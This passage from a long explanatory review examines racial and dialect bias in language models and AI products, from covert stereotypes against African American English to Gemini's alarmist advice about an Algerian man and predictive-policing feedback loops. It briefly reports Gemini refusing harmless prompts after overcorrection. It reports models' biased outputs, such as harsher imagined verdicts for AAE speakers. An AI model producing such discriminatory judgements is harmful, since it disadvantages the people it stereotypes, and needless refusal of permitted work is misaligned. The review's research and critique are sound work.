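The words the models associated with AAE speakers matched the 1933 survey most closely and each later survey less well, with agreement close to chance by 2012. The models left out the positive words from the 1933 survey, such as "musical" and "religious". Their top five words were more negative on a favourability scale than those in any of the surveys.

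Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes are worse than any that researchers have recorded in people. But the comparison mixes two cues, because the surveys asked people about a named group, whereas the models judged the writers of particular tweets. People also judge AAE speakers harshly. In a 2022 experiment that the paper cites, listeners rated a Black speaker giving an alibi as more criminal and less trustworthy when he used AAE than when he used standard English. The 1933 survey didn't ask respondents to judge writers by their text, so we don't know which traits they would have chosen. The models' scores are also relative, so "dirty" can top the list even if the model rarely predicts it after either version of a tweet.

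Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general bias against nonstandard writing or against dialects could explain the results, and found that neither did. A single feature of African American English, such as "finna" for something about to happen or the unchanging "be" for something habitual, was enough to raise the probability of the stereotyped words. Texts with more of these features raised it further.

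### Jobs, convictions and death sentences

The same method can match speakers to occupations. Across 84 occupations, the average association with AAE was slightly negative (−0.046), meaning a typical job's probability was roughly 4 or 5 per cent lower for AAE speakers. Psychologist, professor and economist were among the occupations least associated with AAE, while cook, soldier, guard and several jobs in music and entertainment were among the most. Association with AAE explained about a fifth of the variation in occupational prestige.

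Hofmann and colleagues gave each model imaginary criminal trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. They then checked which outcome the model gave a higher probability.

| Imaginary trial | Statement in AAE | Statement in standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified crime: convicted rather than acquitted | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| First-degree murder: death rather than life in prison | 27.7% | 22.8% |

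AAE raised convictions by about a tenth and death sentences by about a fifth in relative terms. The direction was the same in every model family except T5, where only the base version differed, giving fewer death sentences for AAE.

No court would try someone on the basis of a tweet alone, and the 62 per cent conviction rate for harmless sentences in standard English shows how little the verdicts depend on evidence. Like the CLIP test with the label "criminal", the task has no right answer, so the useful measure is the gap between the dialects. That gap shows that dialect can change a decision when a model has almost nothing else to go on. These trials did not test how much dialect would affect a decision based on a full case file.

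### Larger models and human feedback

Among the models Hofmann and colleagues tested, larger ones showed less overt prejudice than smaller ones but more covert prejudice. The larger models were also better at predicting text in African American English, so poor comprehension of the dialect cannot explain their stronger covert prejudice.

The researchers tested the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which it trained with human feedback. The table gives the average favourability of the five strongest adjectives, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

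| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Given text in AAE | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt descriptions went from mildly negative to clearly positive. The covert ones hardly moved, and the small change could easily be chance. The gap between them more than doubled, from 0.9 to 2.1, entirely because the overt descriptions improved. This wider gap is what Hofmann and colleagues mean when they say that feedback can make the discrepancy worse. The feedback did not measurably worsen the covert stereotypes themselves.

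They also write that feedback teaches models to conceal their racism. This suggests that the models hide an attitude they still hold, which the results don't establish. A plainer reading is that training on sentences that name Black people did not carry over to sentences that don't. Comparing one pair of models also cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effects of other changes OpenAI made between them.

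Their explanation of where the covert stereotypes come from is more persuasive. Web text contains parodies of AAE written to mock its speakers, and filters for slurs and open abuse aren't designed to remove them. Raters recognize open racism and developers test for it, but in 2024 hardly anyone tested for prejudice against a dialect. The finding also fits the checkpoint evidence from Yahia and colleagues, who found that later training left most of a model's earlier stereotypes in place.

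### Newer tests of dialect

GPT-4, the most recent model in that study, is several generations old. Work published in 2026 uses newer models, though mostly small ones.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reused the 2,019 translated pairs to test Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, laziness and rudeness, instead of predicting a word. It saw the two versions of a tweet either separately or side by side. The AAE versions got worse ratings both ways, and the gap was considerably larger side by side. Other versions of Llama did not show this increase consistently.

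The difference matters because many real tasks are comparisons. An employer who asks a model to rank ten applicants is doing something closer to the side-by-side test than to the separate one. But a comparison also prompts the model to look for a difference, and when two tweets mean the same thing, they differ only in wording. Traits such as "articulate" make this worse, because a model that rates a tweet in AAE as less articulate may be applying the standards of a school essay. That is a prejudice about language, but not quite the same as calling the writer stupid or lazy.

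Telling the model which tweet was in which dialect increased the gap further. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the earlier finding by Hofmann and colleagues that overt bias is milder. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, with no text to judge, while Kondapally and colleagues labeled particular tweets by dialect. A model could have learned from its raters to speak well of Black people without learning how to respond to the label "African-American Vernacular English".

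*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini. When Claude Haiku had to choose between "software engineer" and "janitor", it chose "janitor" for 14 of 15 sentences in African American English (AAE) and 8 of 15 in standard English. It called the AAE writer "lazy" ten times and the standard English writer three times. It suggested the names Deshawn, Jamal and Tyrone for AAE writers, which shows that the dialect alone signalled race.

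The researchers then split the work among three copies of a model, called a multi-agent system. The first wrote an answer, the second criticised any unsupported assumptions in it, and the third revised it. Another AI model scored every answer for bias from 1 to 10. The average gap in scores between the dialects fell from 2.03 to 0.38 for Claude Haiku, from 1.19 to 0.51 for Llama and from 0.25 to about zero for Phi-4. Asking a single model to reason step by step helped Claude Haiku, which began to refuse some of the tasks, but widened Llama's gap to 1.95.

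The study uses only fifteen pairs of sentences, and some are poorly matched. "I am exhausted" is paired with "I be tired as hell", which differs in crudeness as well as dialect, and one of the supposedly standard sentences contains "ain't". The AI judge may also have its own biases about dialect. Ullasci and colleagues call the study exploratory, and its results suggest that the old effect has not vanished from a commercial model of late 2025.

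Of these studies, a Dutch one tested the strongest recent models. It examined Straattaal, or "street language", a way of speaking Dutch that developed in cities among the children of migrants and their friends, with words from Sranan (a language of Suriname), Moroccan languages and English. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a mixed list of Straattaal and standard words and asked them to assign each word to one of two names, such as Mohamed and Thomas. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the model assigned every word as expected, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Qwen3-30B scored only 0.05. Naming the language varieties and ethnic categories in the prompt raised the scores, as naming the dialect did in the American study and in earlier German work.

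A high score here is not clearly a fault, because a model that knows where Straattaal words come from will tend to link them with migrant families. *Doekoe*, the Straattaal word for money, comes from Sranan, for example. The 83 Dutch people in the study made the same link, even though some of them used Straattaal themselves. The scores show that good current models can pick up an ethnic signal from a few slang words, even in a smaller language than English. A separate measurement is needed to tell whether the models also rate the speaker more negatively. Dutch participants rated Straattaal 44 points lower than standard Dutch on a 100-point scale from negative to positive, and Oldenhof and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in the models' ratings.

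### Associations behind acceptable answers

The Dutch test uses a method that Bai, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). It does for chatbots what WEAT did for embeddings, without any access to a model's internal numbers. The prompt lists some words and asks the model to write one of two names after each. To score the answers, the researcher takes the share of words in each category that went to the stereotyped name, adds the two shares and subtracts 1:

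score = share of negative words given to the Black name + share of positive words given to the white name − 1

If a model assigns seven of eight negative words to "Jamal" and six of eight positive words to "Greg", its score is 0.875 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.625. Random assignment would give a score near 0, as would assigning every word to the same name.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models that showed little bias when asked directly about social groups, and found widespread associations that matched common stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, including links between race and crime. In a second test, the models made small decisions about pairs of people, because psychologists have found that choosing between two candidates reveals bias more readily than rating each alone. The side-by-side results for dialect are consistent with that finding.

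Researchers often call such associations "implicit", a term from the psychology of automatic reactions. Oldenhof and colleagues caution that for a language model the term describes only the indirect way of asking. The prompt shows the names openly and requires the model to assign "murder" or "joy" to one of them. A model that would never make the pairing unprompted may still make it when the format leaves no way to decline. Its training data may also include many descriptions of the psychologists' test on which the format is based.

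Measured bias can also depend on whether a model reasons before it answers. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) ran the word association test on models with and without written reasoning before the answer, and found that reasoning reduced the bias in some cases but not all. The Dutch researchers had kept reasoning to a minimum. Many leading systems of late 2026 reason before they answer, so tests that switch reasoning off may overstate the bias that users of those systems encounter.

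Less artificial tests have also found stereotypes. StereoTales, a study by the AI testing company Giskard, covered 23 models in ten languages, including models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables »* (2026), all of them reproduced harmful associations. None of the developers tested has therefore solved the problem, and it is not confined to English. The result does not show how often each model makes such associations, because a model that did so in one story out of a thousand would count the same as one that did so in one out of ten.

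### Gemini and the word "Algerian"

In August 2026 the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two Google searches, which Saliou (2026) describes in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans*, an article for the French site Next. She first searched for "I am alone with an Italian", worded in the feminine. The AI summary at the top of the results advised her to enjoy the Italian charm but to listen to her intuition if she did not feel safe. When she replaced "Italian" with "Algerian", the new summary told her by its second sentence to call the police on 17, or text the emergency number 114, if she felt in danger.

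Both answers mentioned safety, but the first emphasized a pleasant evening and added a caution, while the second emphasized a possible emergency. The nationality was the only thing in the query that could justify the change. This is overt bias as the term is used here, because the prompt named the group, and it appeared in a product Google had released to the public.

Journalists soon repeated the experiment. Saliou tried various nationalities and ethnic groups on Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. To varying degrees, all three favoured the Western nationalities tested and disfavoured several African ones. All three presented *gitans*, a French word for some Roma communities, as dangerous from the outset. Imperatrice's Numerama article *« Je suis avec un Algérien »* (2026) also compared several models and origins. Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) describes how the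 accusations of racism spread widely through the French media.

*Google corrige busca com IA* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Google had corrected its AI search by 24 August and that some of the faulty answers had linked Muslims with danger. Le Fil IA's *Gemini est-elle raciste… ou simplement moins hypocrite que nous ?* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that results for this kind of search "are not what they should be". It says that the same searches produced neutral answers a few days later and asked for more context. AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles, and no person reads them before publication. The article dates Google's reply to 20 August, but Saliou says the comedian found the problem on 23 August, so at least one of those dates is wrong.

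The answers had little claim to statistical accuracy, although Le Fil IA presents the episode as a conflict between such accuracy and the risk of stigma. The query included no fact about the man except his nationality, and even a real difference between two countries' crime rates would reveal almost nothing about one man in a room with someone who may have invited him. The answers more likely reflect the text that surrounds such phrases. If French web pages mention being alone with an Algerian mostly in reports of assaults or in anti-immigrant posts, both the training data and the pages a search retrieves will be skewed towards alarm, as the Eastfield archive was. An AI summary of search results can draw on either, so the answer alone does not show which was responsible.

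### When models favour the stigmatised group

Some careful tests find bias in the opposite direction. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, by Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), tested Claude 2 on 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan or offer someone a job, and varied the person's stated age, gender and race. Without special instructions, the model was more likely to decide in favour of women and people who were not white, including Black and Hispanic people, than otherwise identical white men. The effect was smaller when the prompt gave a name associated with a race instead of stating the person's race. More recently, Karvonen and Marks found that several leading models favoured Black over white candidates when a hiring prompt included realistic details about the employer.

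Résumé audits also tend to find much smaller gaps than the adjective lists would suggest. An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five language models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores than men with the same qualifications, and gave Black men lower ones. The researchers estimated that the differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points. A résumé full of relevant experience gives a model more to judge by than a single tweet does, so a name has less influence on the result than dialect does. A gap of that size still affects many people over millions of applications, but a study that averaged over men and women could easily have missed it.

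Google went too far in correcting Gemini's image generation. In February 2024 it stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, after users asked for German soldiers of 1943 and received some who were Black or Asian. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. It also said the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

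The tuning addressed a real problem, since untuned image generators tend to draw engineers as white men. But a rule that adds variety to every picture does not change what a model has learned about engineers or soldiers. It adds a second skew to the first, and the results are absurd when the two do not cancel out. Some critics call the 2024 pictures proof that AI discriminates against white people, and others call the 2026 answers proof that it is racist against Algerians. Each group is generalising from how one product handled one kind of request.

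### Why the direction changes

The results need not contradict each other, even for a single model. Suppose a model has learned to lower a loan applicant's score by 4 points when something suggests the applicant is Black, and safety training has taught it to add 6 points when the prompt states that the applicant is Black. An applicant described as Black then scores 2 points above an identical white applicant, while one whose race is unstated but who writes in AAE scores 4 points below. An audit that states race would show a preference for Black applicants, while one that varies only dialect would show a prejudice against them. The effect of a name, which suggests race without stating it, should fall somewhere in between, and this is roughly what Tamkin and colleagues found.

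Stating race does not always help, so that cannot be the whole explanation. AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026), in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, told four small models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to pretend to be a person of a given age, race and gender. The models then read news headlines and rated how that person would feel, for example calm or angry. In 82 of the 84 comparisons with a statistically significant difference, the models gave Black characters more negative feelings than white ones. This held for headlines unrelated to race and after the prompt said whether the headline was true. Haq and Saldías had similarly found that chatbots refused more requests from users described as Black.

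| Test | Cue | Task | Result for the Black or African group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Dialect | Describe the writer, choose a job or verdict | Worse |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Race stated | Describe the group | Positive in the newer models |
| Kondapally and colleagues | Dialect, named or not | Rate a tweet | Worse, more so when named |
| An and colleagues | Name | Score a résumé | Slightly worse for Black men |
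| Tamkin and colleagues | Race stated | Approve or refuse | Better |
| AlDahoul and colleagues | Race stated | Play a character | More negative feelings |
| Saliou | Nationality stated | Give advice | Worse for several African nationalities |

The task seems to matter as much as the cue. Developers have good reason to train models against discrimination in obvious cases, such as a loan application from a person described as Black or a direct question about what Black people are like. Playing a character is different, because the instruction asks for an imitation, and the obvious way to imitate someone known only by age, race and gender is to draw on how people write about that group. Advice to a woman alone with a man does not look like a question about race, and developers were probably focused on her safety. This account fits the table, but none of these tests was designed to check it.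 A fair test would give one model the same person in the same task, change only the cue, and then repeat the comparison for other tasks.

Differences in method add to the confusion. The trait lists rank words by how much the cue shifts them, so a list can look shocking even when every shift is tiny. A count such as 82 out of 84 shows the direction of an effect but not its size. Forced choices produce gaps that might disappear if the model could answer "I can't tell." It is also unclear whether every gap is a bias in the same sense. If a model attributes more anger to a Black character, it could be repeating a stereotype of angry Black people or reflecting surveys in which Black Americans report more worry about being treated unfairly, though the second explanation fits poorly when the headline is unrelated to race.

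### Whether each generation is worse

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026), a commentary, makes the much stronger claim that bias in AI "intensifies across model generations". Banaji is one of the psychologists who developed the study of implicit bias. The commentary proposes a public register of models' biases, a tax on the most biased models, and standards that tighten over time so that no new model could be more biased than the last.

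The commentary contains no new data, and the five papers it cites for the growth of bias are weaker support than the sentence suggests. One of them, the dialect study, reports a trend with model size, and most of its comparisons were between large and small versions of the same model, trained on the same data. Its only comparison of an earlier model with its successor, GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, found no significant change in covert stereotypes and a marked improvement in overt ones. Two other papers, on judging character from the shape of a face and on preferences that models develop between invented groups, do not concern race. The remaining two, by Bai and colleagues and by Zhao and others, deal with social stereotypes, and the commentary relies on the second, along with the dialect study, for its claim that covert bias grows as models scale. Newer models are usually larger, but most developers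 now release small new models too, so size and generation do not always rise together.

Evidence from elsewhere is no firmer. For *AfriStereo*, Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,163 stereotypes from volunteers in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria and tested eleven models released between 2019 and 2024. Nine significantly favoured the stereotype over its opposite, mostly for age, profession and gender. This is good evidence that the problem has lasted, but not that it has grown. In the Dutch results, the newest large commercial models did score highest, but the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored above the 27-billion version, and Oldenhof and colleagues found no consistent effect of size. Those scores also depend partly on knowing the slang, so a better model should score higher even if its prejudices had stayed the same.

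Marin-Llobet and colleagues also say that language models' outputs are more biased than both their training data and the people who wrote it. They cite the dialect paper for this, but it compares models with surveys of people, not with the training text, so it cannot show that models amplify the bias in their training data. Neither can the study of image generators by Bianchi and others, which they also cite.

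In the tests that measured both, safety training improved what models say about Black people far more than what they infer from a dialect. No published evidence shows that the dialect problem goes away by itself as models improve. To find out whether it is growing, researchers would need to test several successive models from one developer using the same prompts and settings, with reasoning both on and off. Researchers outside the companies can do this only if developers keep old models available, as Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask them to.

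## How outputs feed back into people and new data

Most tests of bias examine a model's outputs at a single moment. But people act on those outputs, and their actions leave records that the next model may learn from. Outputs can also directly affect both the people a system describes or misunderstands and those who only see what it produces.

### Patrols that follow the record

Suppose Eastfield and Westbrook, a mostly white district, have the same amount of crime, but past police records show 60 incidents in Eastfield and 40 in Westbrook. Officers record only the crimes they come across on patrol. If the department sends every patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, the next 100 recorded incidents all come from Eastfield, and the totals become 160 and 40. Eastfield's share has risen from 60 to 80 per cent, although every entry is accurate and nobody there has behaved differently.

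Other ways of assigning patrols would give different totals after the same 100 incidents, on average:

| Where patrols go | Eastfield | Westbrook | Eastfield's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the district with the longer record | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| To each district in proportion to its record | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Equally to both | 110 | 90 | 55% |

The proportional rule looks fair, but it preserves the original skew. Only equal patrols move the record towards the truth.

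Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied this problem with police records from Oakland, California. They used an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold forecasts of where crime would occur. The algorithm considers only the type, place and time of past crimes. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population resembling Oakland's. Estimated drug use varied little across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

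Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the records for each day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about equal. This disparity came from a skew already in the arrests, without any feedback. To add feedback, they assumed that officers would record 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these extra crimes to the next day's data. The forecasts for the targeted places then moved further and further above those for the rest of the city.

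Nobody measured that 20 per cent, and Motherboard's *Minority Retort: Why Oakland Police Turned Down Predictive Policing* reports that the department did not adopt the software. The drug-use estimates are also open to question because they locate offences by where users live. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), replies that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It correctly adds that the feedback result would hold even if the estimates were wrong, but the result still depends on officers finding more crime where they patrol more.

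### Why a small difference can grow

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the process as an urn of coloured balls. Each colour represents a district and each ball a recorded incident. Every day an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of the same colour.

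When the districts have equal crime, each district's long-run share of the balls in the urn is random, and the odds depend only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with 60 balls for Eastfield and 40 for Westbrook, Eastfield's share will probably settle between 50 and 70 per cent, and more data will not correct the imbalance.

When crime rates differ, the model does worse. The chance that the next recorded incident comes from district A is

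P(A) = n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

Here n is the number of balls a district has, and λ is the chance that a patrol there finds a crime. Suppose λ is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, and each district has 50 balls. B then accounts for 52.4 per cent of the next incidents, slightly more than its 50 per cent share of the record. This raises its share of patrols, which raises its share of incidents again. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually receives every patrol, although dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give it 52.4 per cent.

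This drift can be very slow. Leaving chance aside, the formula implies that the two districts would need about 7,200 recorded incidents in total before B held 60 per cent of the record, and more than a trillion before it held 90 per cent. The drift is much faster when the rates differ more or when the model forgets old incidents, as PredPol's algorithm does. In a simulation that used Oakland data and gradually forgot old incidents, the urn model sent all patrols to the area with the most recorded incidents. Estimated drug use justified sending that area 56.7 per cent of patrols when it was paired with the second-ranked area, and 61.0 per cent when it was paired with a randomly chosen one.

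Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the record regardless of where officers are. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives the top area about 60 per cent of patrols in the first comparison and 66 per cent in the second. Those shares are still too high, but only by 3 to 5 percentage points.

Breaking the loop requires a record that doesn't depend on where the police go. Ensign and colleagues do this by keeping each discovered incident with a probability equal to the share of patrols sent to the other district. Suppose Eastfield and Westbrook have equal crime, but nine patrols in ten go to Eastfield. Officers then find 90 incidents in Eastfield for every 10 in Westbrook. Keeping a tenth of the Eastfield incidents and nine tenths of the Westbrook ones leaves, on average, nine of each.

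In simulations, this correction kept PredPol's forecasts close to the right division, though they remained noisy. The correction works only if patrols discover crime at its true rate in both places. If officers search more people in Eastfield, or overlook fewer offences there, the corrected record will still exaggerate its crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail in that case.

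### What happened when police used forecasts

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which officers received patrol areas chosen by either an algorithm or human crime analysts. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Brantingham and Mohler had an interest in the result because they had helped to found the predictive policing company PredPol, but random assignment makes the trial stronger evidence about actual arrests than a simulation.

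The Los Angeles trial tested whether the algorithm skewed arrests more than the analysts' choices did. It would have shown no difference if both sent officers to the same over-policed neighbourhoods. The algorithm also forecast burglary and car crime, which victims usually report themselves, so the feedback loop should be weaker there than for drug possession. This kind of comparison also could not detect a skew that builds up in the records over years. A runaway loop is well established mathematically, but neither the Oakland simulations nor the Los Angeles trial showed one in a working police department.

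### People who adopt a model's preferences

A common safeguard in hiring is to have a person make the final decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a biased system or follow it. The 528 people they recruited online completed 1,526 usable rounds of résumé screening for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper.

In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Two qualified candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Names and student societies signalled race. Because participants had to choose three, those who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations and based the moderate level of bias on how three real language models had ranked résumés.

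The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

| Recommendations | Rate at which the AI favoured white candidates | Rate at which people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

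When the system's bias was moderate, people's choices matched its recommendations almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. They resisted significantly only when it recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other, and even then their choices differed from its recommendations by only 9 to 15 percentage points across the high- and low-status jobs. Marin-Llobet and colleagues say people pushed back when bias was "extreme and unmistakable", which makes the resistance sound stronger than it was.

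Scepticism only partly protected participants from the AI's influence. Those who rated its recommendations as poor still chose non-white candidates for high-status jobs much more often when the AI severely favoured them. Neither prior hiring experience nor participants' own measured racial associations helped to explain their choices. Taking a test of those associations before the screening seemed to raise the selection of candidates who went against the stereotype by about 13 per cent, but none of the detailed comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

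The experiment probably shows how people behave when they lose nothing by following the system. All four serious candidates were about equally qualified, so the recommendation worked as a tie-breaker. A recruiter who must later work with the person hired, or who sees a weak candidate recommended above a strong one, might resist more. The participants were also online panel members making hypothetical choices.

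Wilson and colleagues always put the round without AI first, so their design could not show whether the bias remained after people stopped using the system. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. In a simulated medical task, people classified images with help from a system that made a systematic error, and they went on making the same kind of error without it. The images were artificial and had nothing to do with race, and the unaided test followed soon afterwards. The study therefore does not show whether recruiters would still hold a racial preference weeks or months after learning it from software.

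If an employer trains its next model on its own biased choices, as could happen with the pymetrics hiring tool, the bias feeds back into the model. Marin-Llobet and colleagues go further, arguing that biases "compound across generations" because people's altered decisions flow into later training data. The hiring experiment supports the first step of that argument, that AI outputs alter people's decisions. It did not include training a new model on the participants' choices, so it cannot show that the bias grows from one generation to the next.

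### Models trained on other models' outputs

Generated text and pictures can also enter training data even if no one acts on them. A model can then stop representing a small group by chance, even if it has no bias toward any group.

Suppose 5 of the 100 pictures in a collection show members of an ethnic minority. A generator learns that rate exactly and draws 100 new pictures. By chance, only 3 of them might show the minority. If the next generator learns only from the 100 new pictures, it starts from 3 per cent. Once a round contains no pictures of the minority, no later model can recover the group. In the long run, there is a 95 per cent chance that the minority will disappear and a 5 per cent chance that it will fill the whole collection. Larger collections slow this process considerably. Keeping the original pictures in every round prevents it, because they pull the rate back towards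 5 per cent.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that models trained on earlier models' output first lost the rare parts of the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that the damage was limited when synthetic data was added to the real data instead of replacing it. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) found that chains of models, each trained on the previous one's output, could lose accuracy, fairness and minority representation even when the first dataset was unbiased.

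These are laboratory simulations of what repeated training could do. Developers usually mix real and generated data and filter both, so the results do not show how much of a released model's racial bias comes from earlier models' output.

*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (Dogan, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) examines models that pass information to each other without being retrained. One model described a photograph in 50 to 60 words, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a new picture from the description. The descriptions rarely mentioned ethnicity, age or gender, so the generator had to fill them in.

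The new pictures showed younger people and, for most emotions, more women. The results for race were mixed. In a collection of close-up faces, people who looked Asian fell from 16.4 to 0.7 per cent of the happy pictures and from 18.1 to 0.4 per cent of the sad ones. People who looked Black rose from 4.7 to 7.3 per cent of the angry pictures, which Dogan and colleagues link to the stereotype of Black anger. But they rose from 8.2 to 19.7 per cent of the happy pictures, a much larger change that does not fit that stereotype.

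A second collection, of people in everyday scenes, had smaller shifts in skin tone. Skin tones became lighter on average in pictures of people working and darker in pictures of dancing and music. Part of the apparent change may come from the labelling, because people labelled the original photographs and an AI model labelled the new ones.

In a smaller check, Dogan and colleagues repeated the describing and drawing steps and found that the content soon stopped changing much, so they used a single pass for the main study. Their findings suggest that one exchange between models can change who appears in a picture, especially when the description omits race, but they do not show that the skew keeps growing with each exchange.

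### When a speech system fails its user

People whom a system serves badly may also draw conclusions about how others see them. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial systems and found an average of 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. Newer systems may do better, but the comparison shows that a product can repeatedly misunderstand some people while working well for others.

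In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 108 Black and white participants to a voice assistant programmed to make either many errors or few. Black participants who encountered many errors felt more self-conscious, had lower self-esteem and were in a less positive mood than Black participants who encountered few. White participants did not show this pattern.

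Random assignment makes it likely that the errors caused the difference. One explanation is that a Black user may connect a misunderstanding to earlier times when people treated their speech as inferior, while a white user is more likely to blame the machine. This would make the system's failure stigmatising even if its output does not mention race. However, the study was small and measured feelings after one session, so it does not show how long the effect lasts or whether it builds with daily use.

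### What images do to their audience

*Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments on media images with 1,800 US adults. In one, participants saw eight fashion magazine covers with only white models, eight with racially varied models, or no covers. They then rated how strongly they associated words such as "beautiful" and "classy" with each racial group. The experiments provided evidence that inclusive images could reduce bias in how people saw minorities, and that images limited to white people or men might reinforce it.

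Participants gave their ratings immediately after seeing the images. The hope that many small shifts add up to lasting change comes from a theory about long-term media exposure, which these experiments did not test. The experiments also used magazine covers and film posters, most of which exclude groups rather than demean them, so they provide little evidence about the effects of pictures that present Black people as criminals.

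*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, most of them white men. Afterwards, participants were more likely to pick a white man from a varied set of faces as the probable financial manager. This links skewed AI output to people's racial judgements, though only over a short period.

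Chatbots may also influence beliefs, but perhaps only in some people. In two experiments with 2,065 participants, Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues (2026) found that humanlike chatbots strengthened conservative women's belief in a sexist stereotype (*Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Increase Belief In a Sexist Stereotype Among Conservative Women*). The stereotype was about gender, so the finding may not apply to race.

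### Why people see AI as White

People also apply racial stereotypes to the AI systems themselves. In *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2026) tested whether Americans associate technologies such as chatbots and self-driving cars with a race. In *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds*, Dolan (2026) describes five main studies and eight supplementary ones.

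In the first of two studies, 459 US adults, divided equally among white, Black, Asian and Hispanic participants, chose a racial group for each of six technologies. They chose White 72 per cent of the time on average. Because a list of races may influence people's answers, 465 people in the second study answered in their own words. They named a race in 75 per cent of their answers, and 71 per cent of those named White, or about 53 per cent of all answers. The question still asked about race, so the figures do not show how often people think of AI as White unprompted.

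Participants tended to see AI as White regardless of their own race, and studies in Japan and India found the same tendency. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz suggest that people associate intelligence and technical skill with White people, and also guess who builds the systems and whose knowledge goes into them. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* reaches a similar conclusion from word embeddings trained on large bodies of text.

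Dolan reports that people who saw AI as White tended to trust its recommendations more, but this correlation could have other causes, such as a general admiration for technology. In a more telling comparison, participants gave less intellectually demanding work to a system described as trained on data from Black and Latino adults than to an identical system described as trained on data from White adults or with no race mentioned. They applied a stereotype about people's abilities to the software.

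No one has yet measured how much this affects real decisions. The Russell Sage Foundation's *The Whiteness of AI and Its Implications for Employment Outcomes* describes a project by the same two psychologists on whether seeing AI as White is related to trust and to beliefs about job losses. Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* looks at robots, which have a visible colour and shape, and reports that researchers disagree about whether racial bias found in the laboratory persists when people meet robots in everyday life.

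## What corrections achieve at each stage

Developers can try to remove racial stereotypes at almost every stage, from the training data to the final decision. The earliest stage is filtering the training text. Most language models learn largely from web pages, and their developers delete pages they consider harmful before training starts.

### Filtering the text

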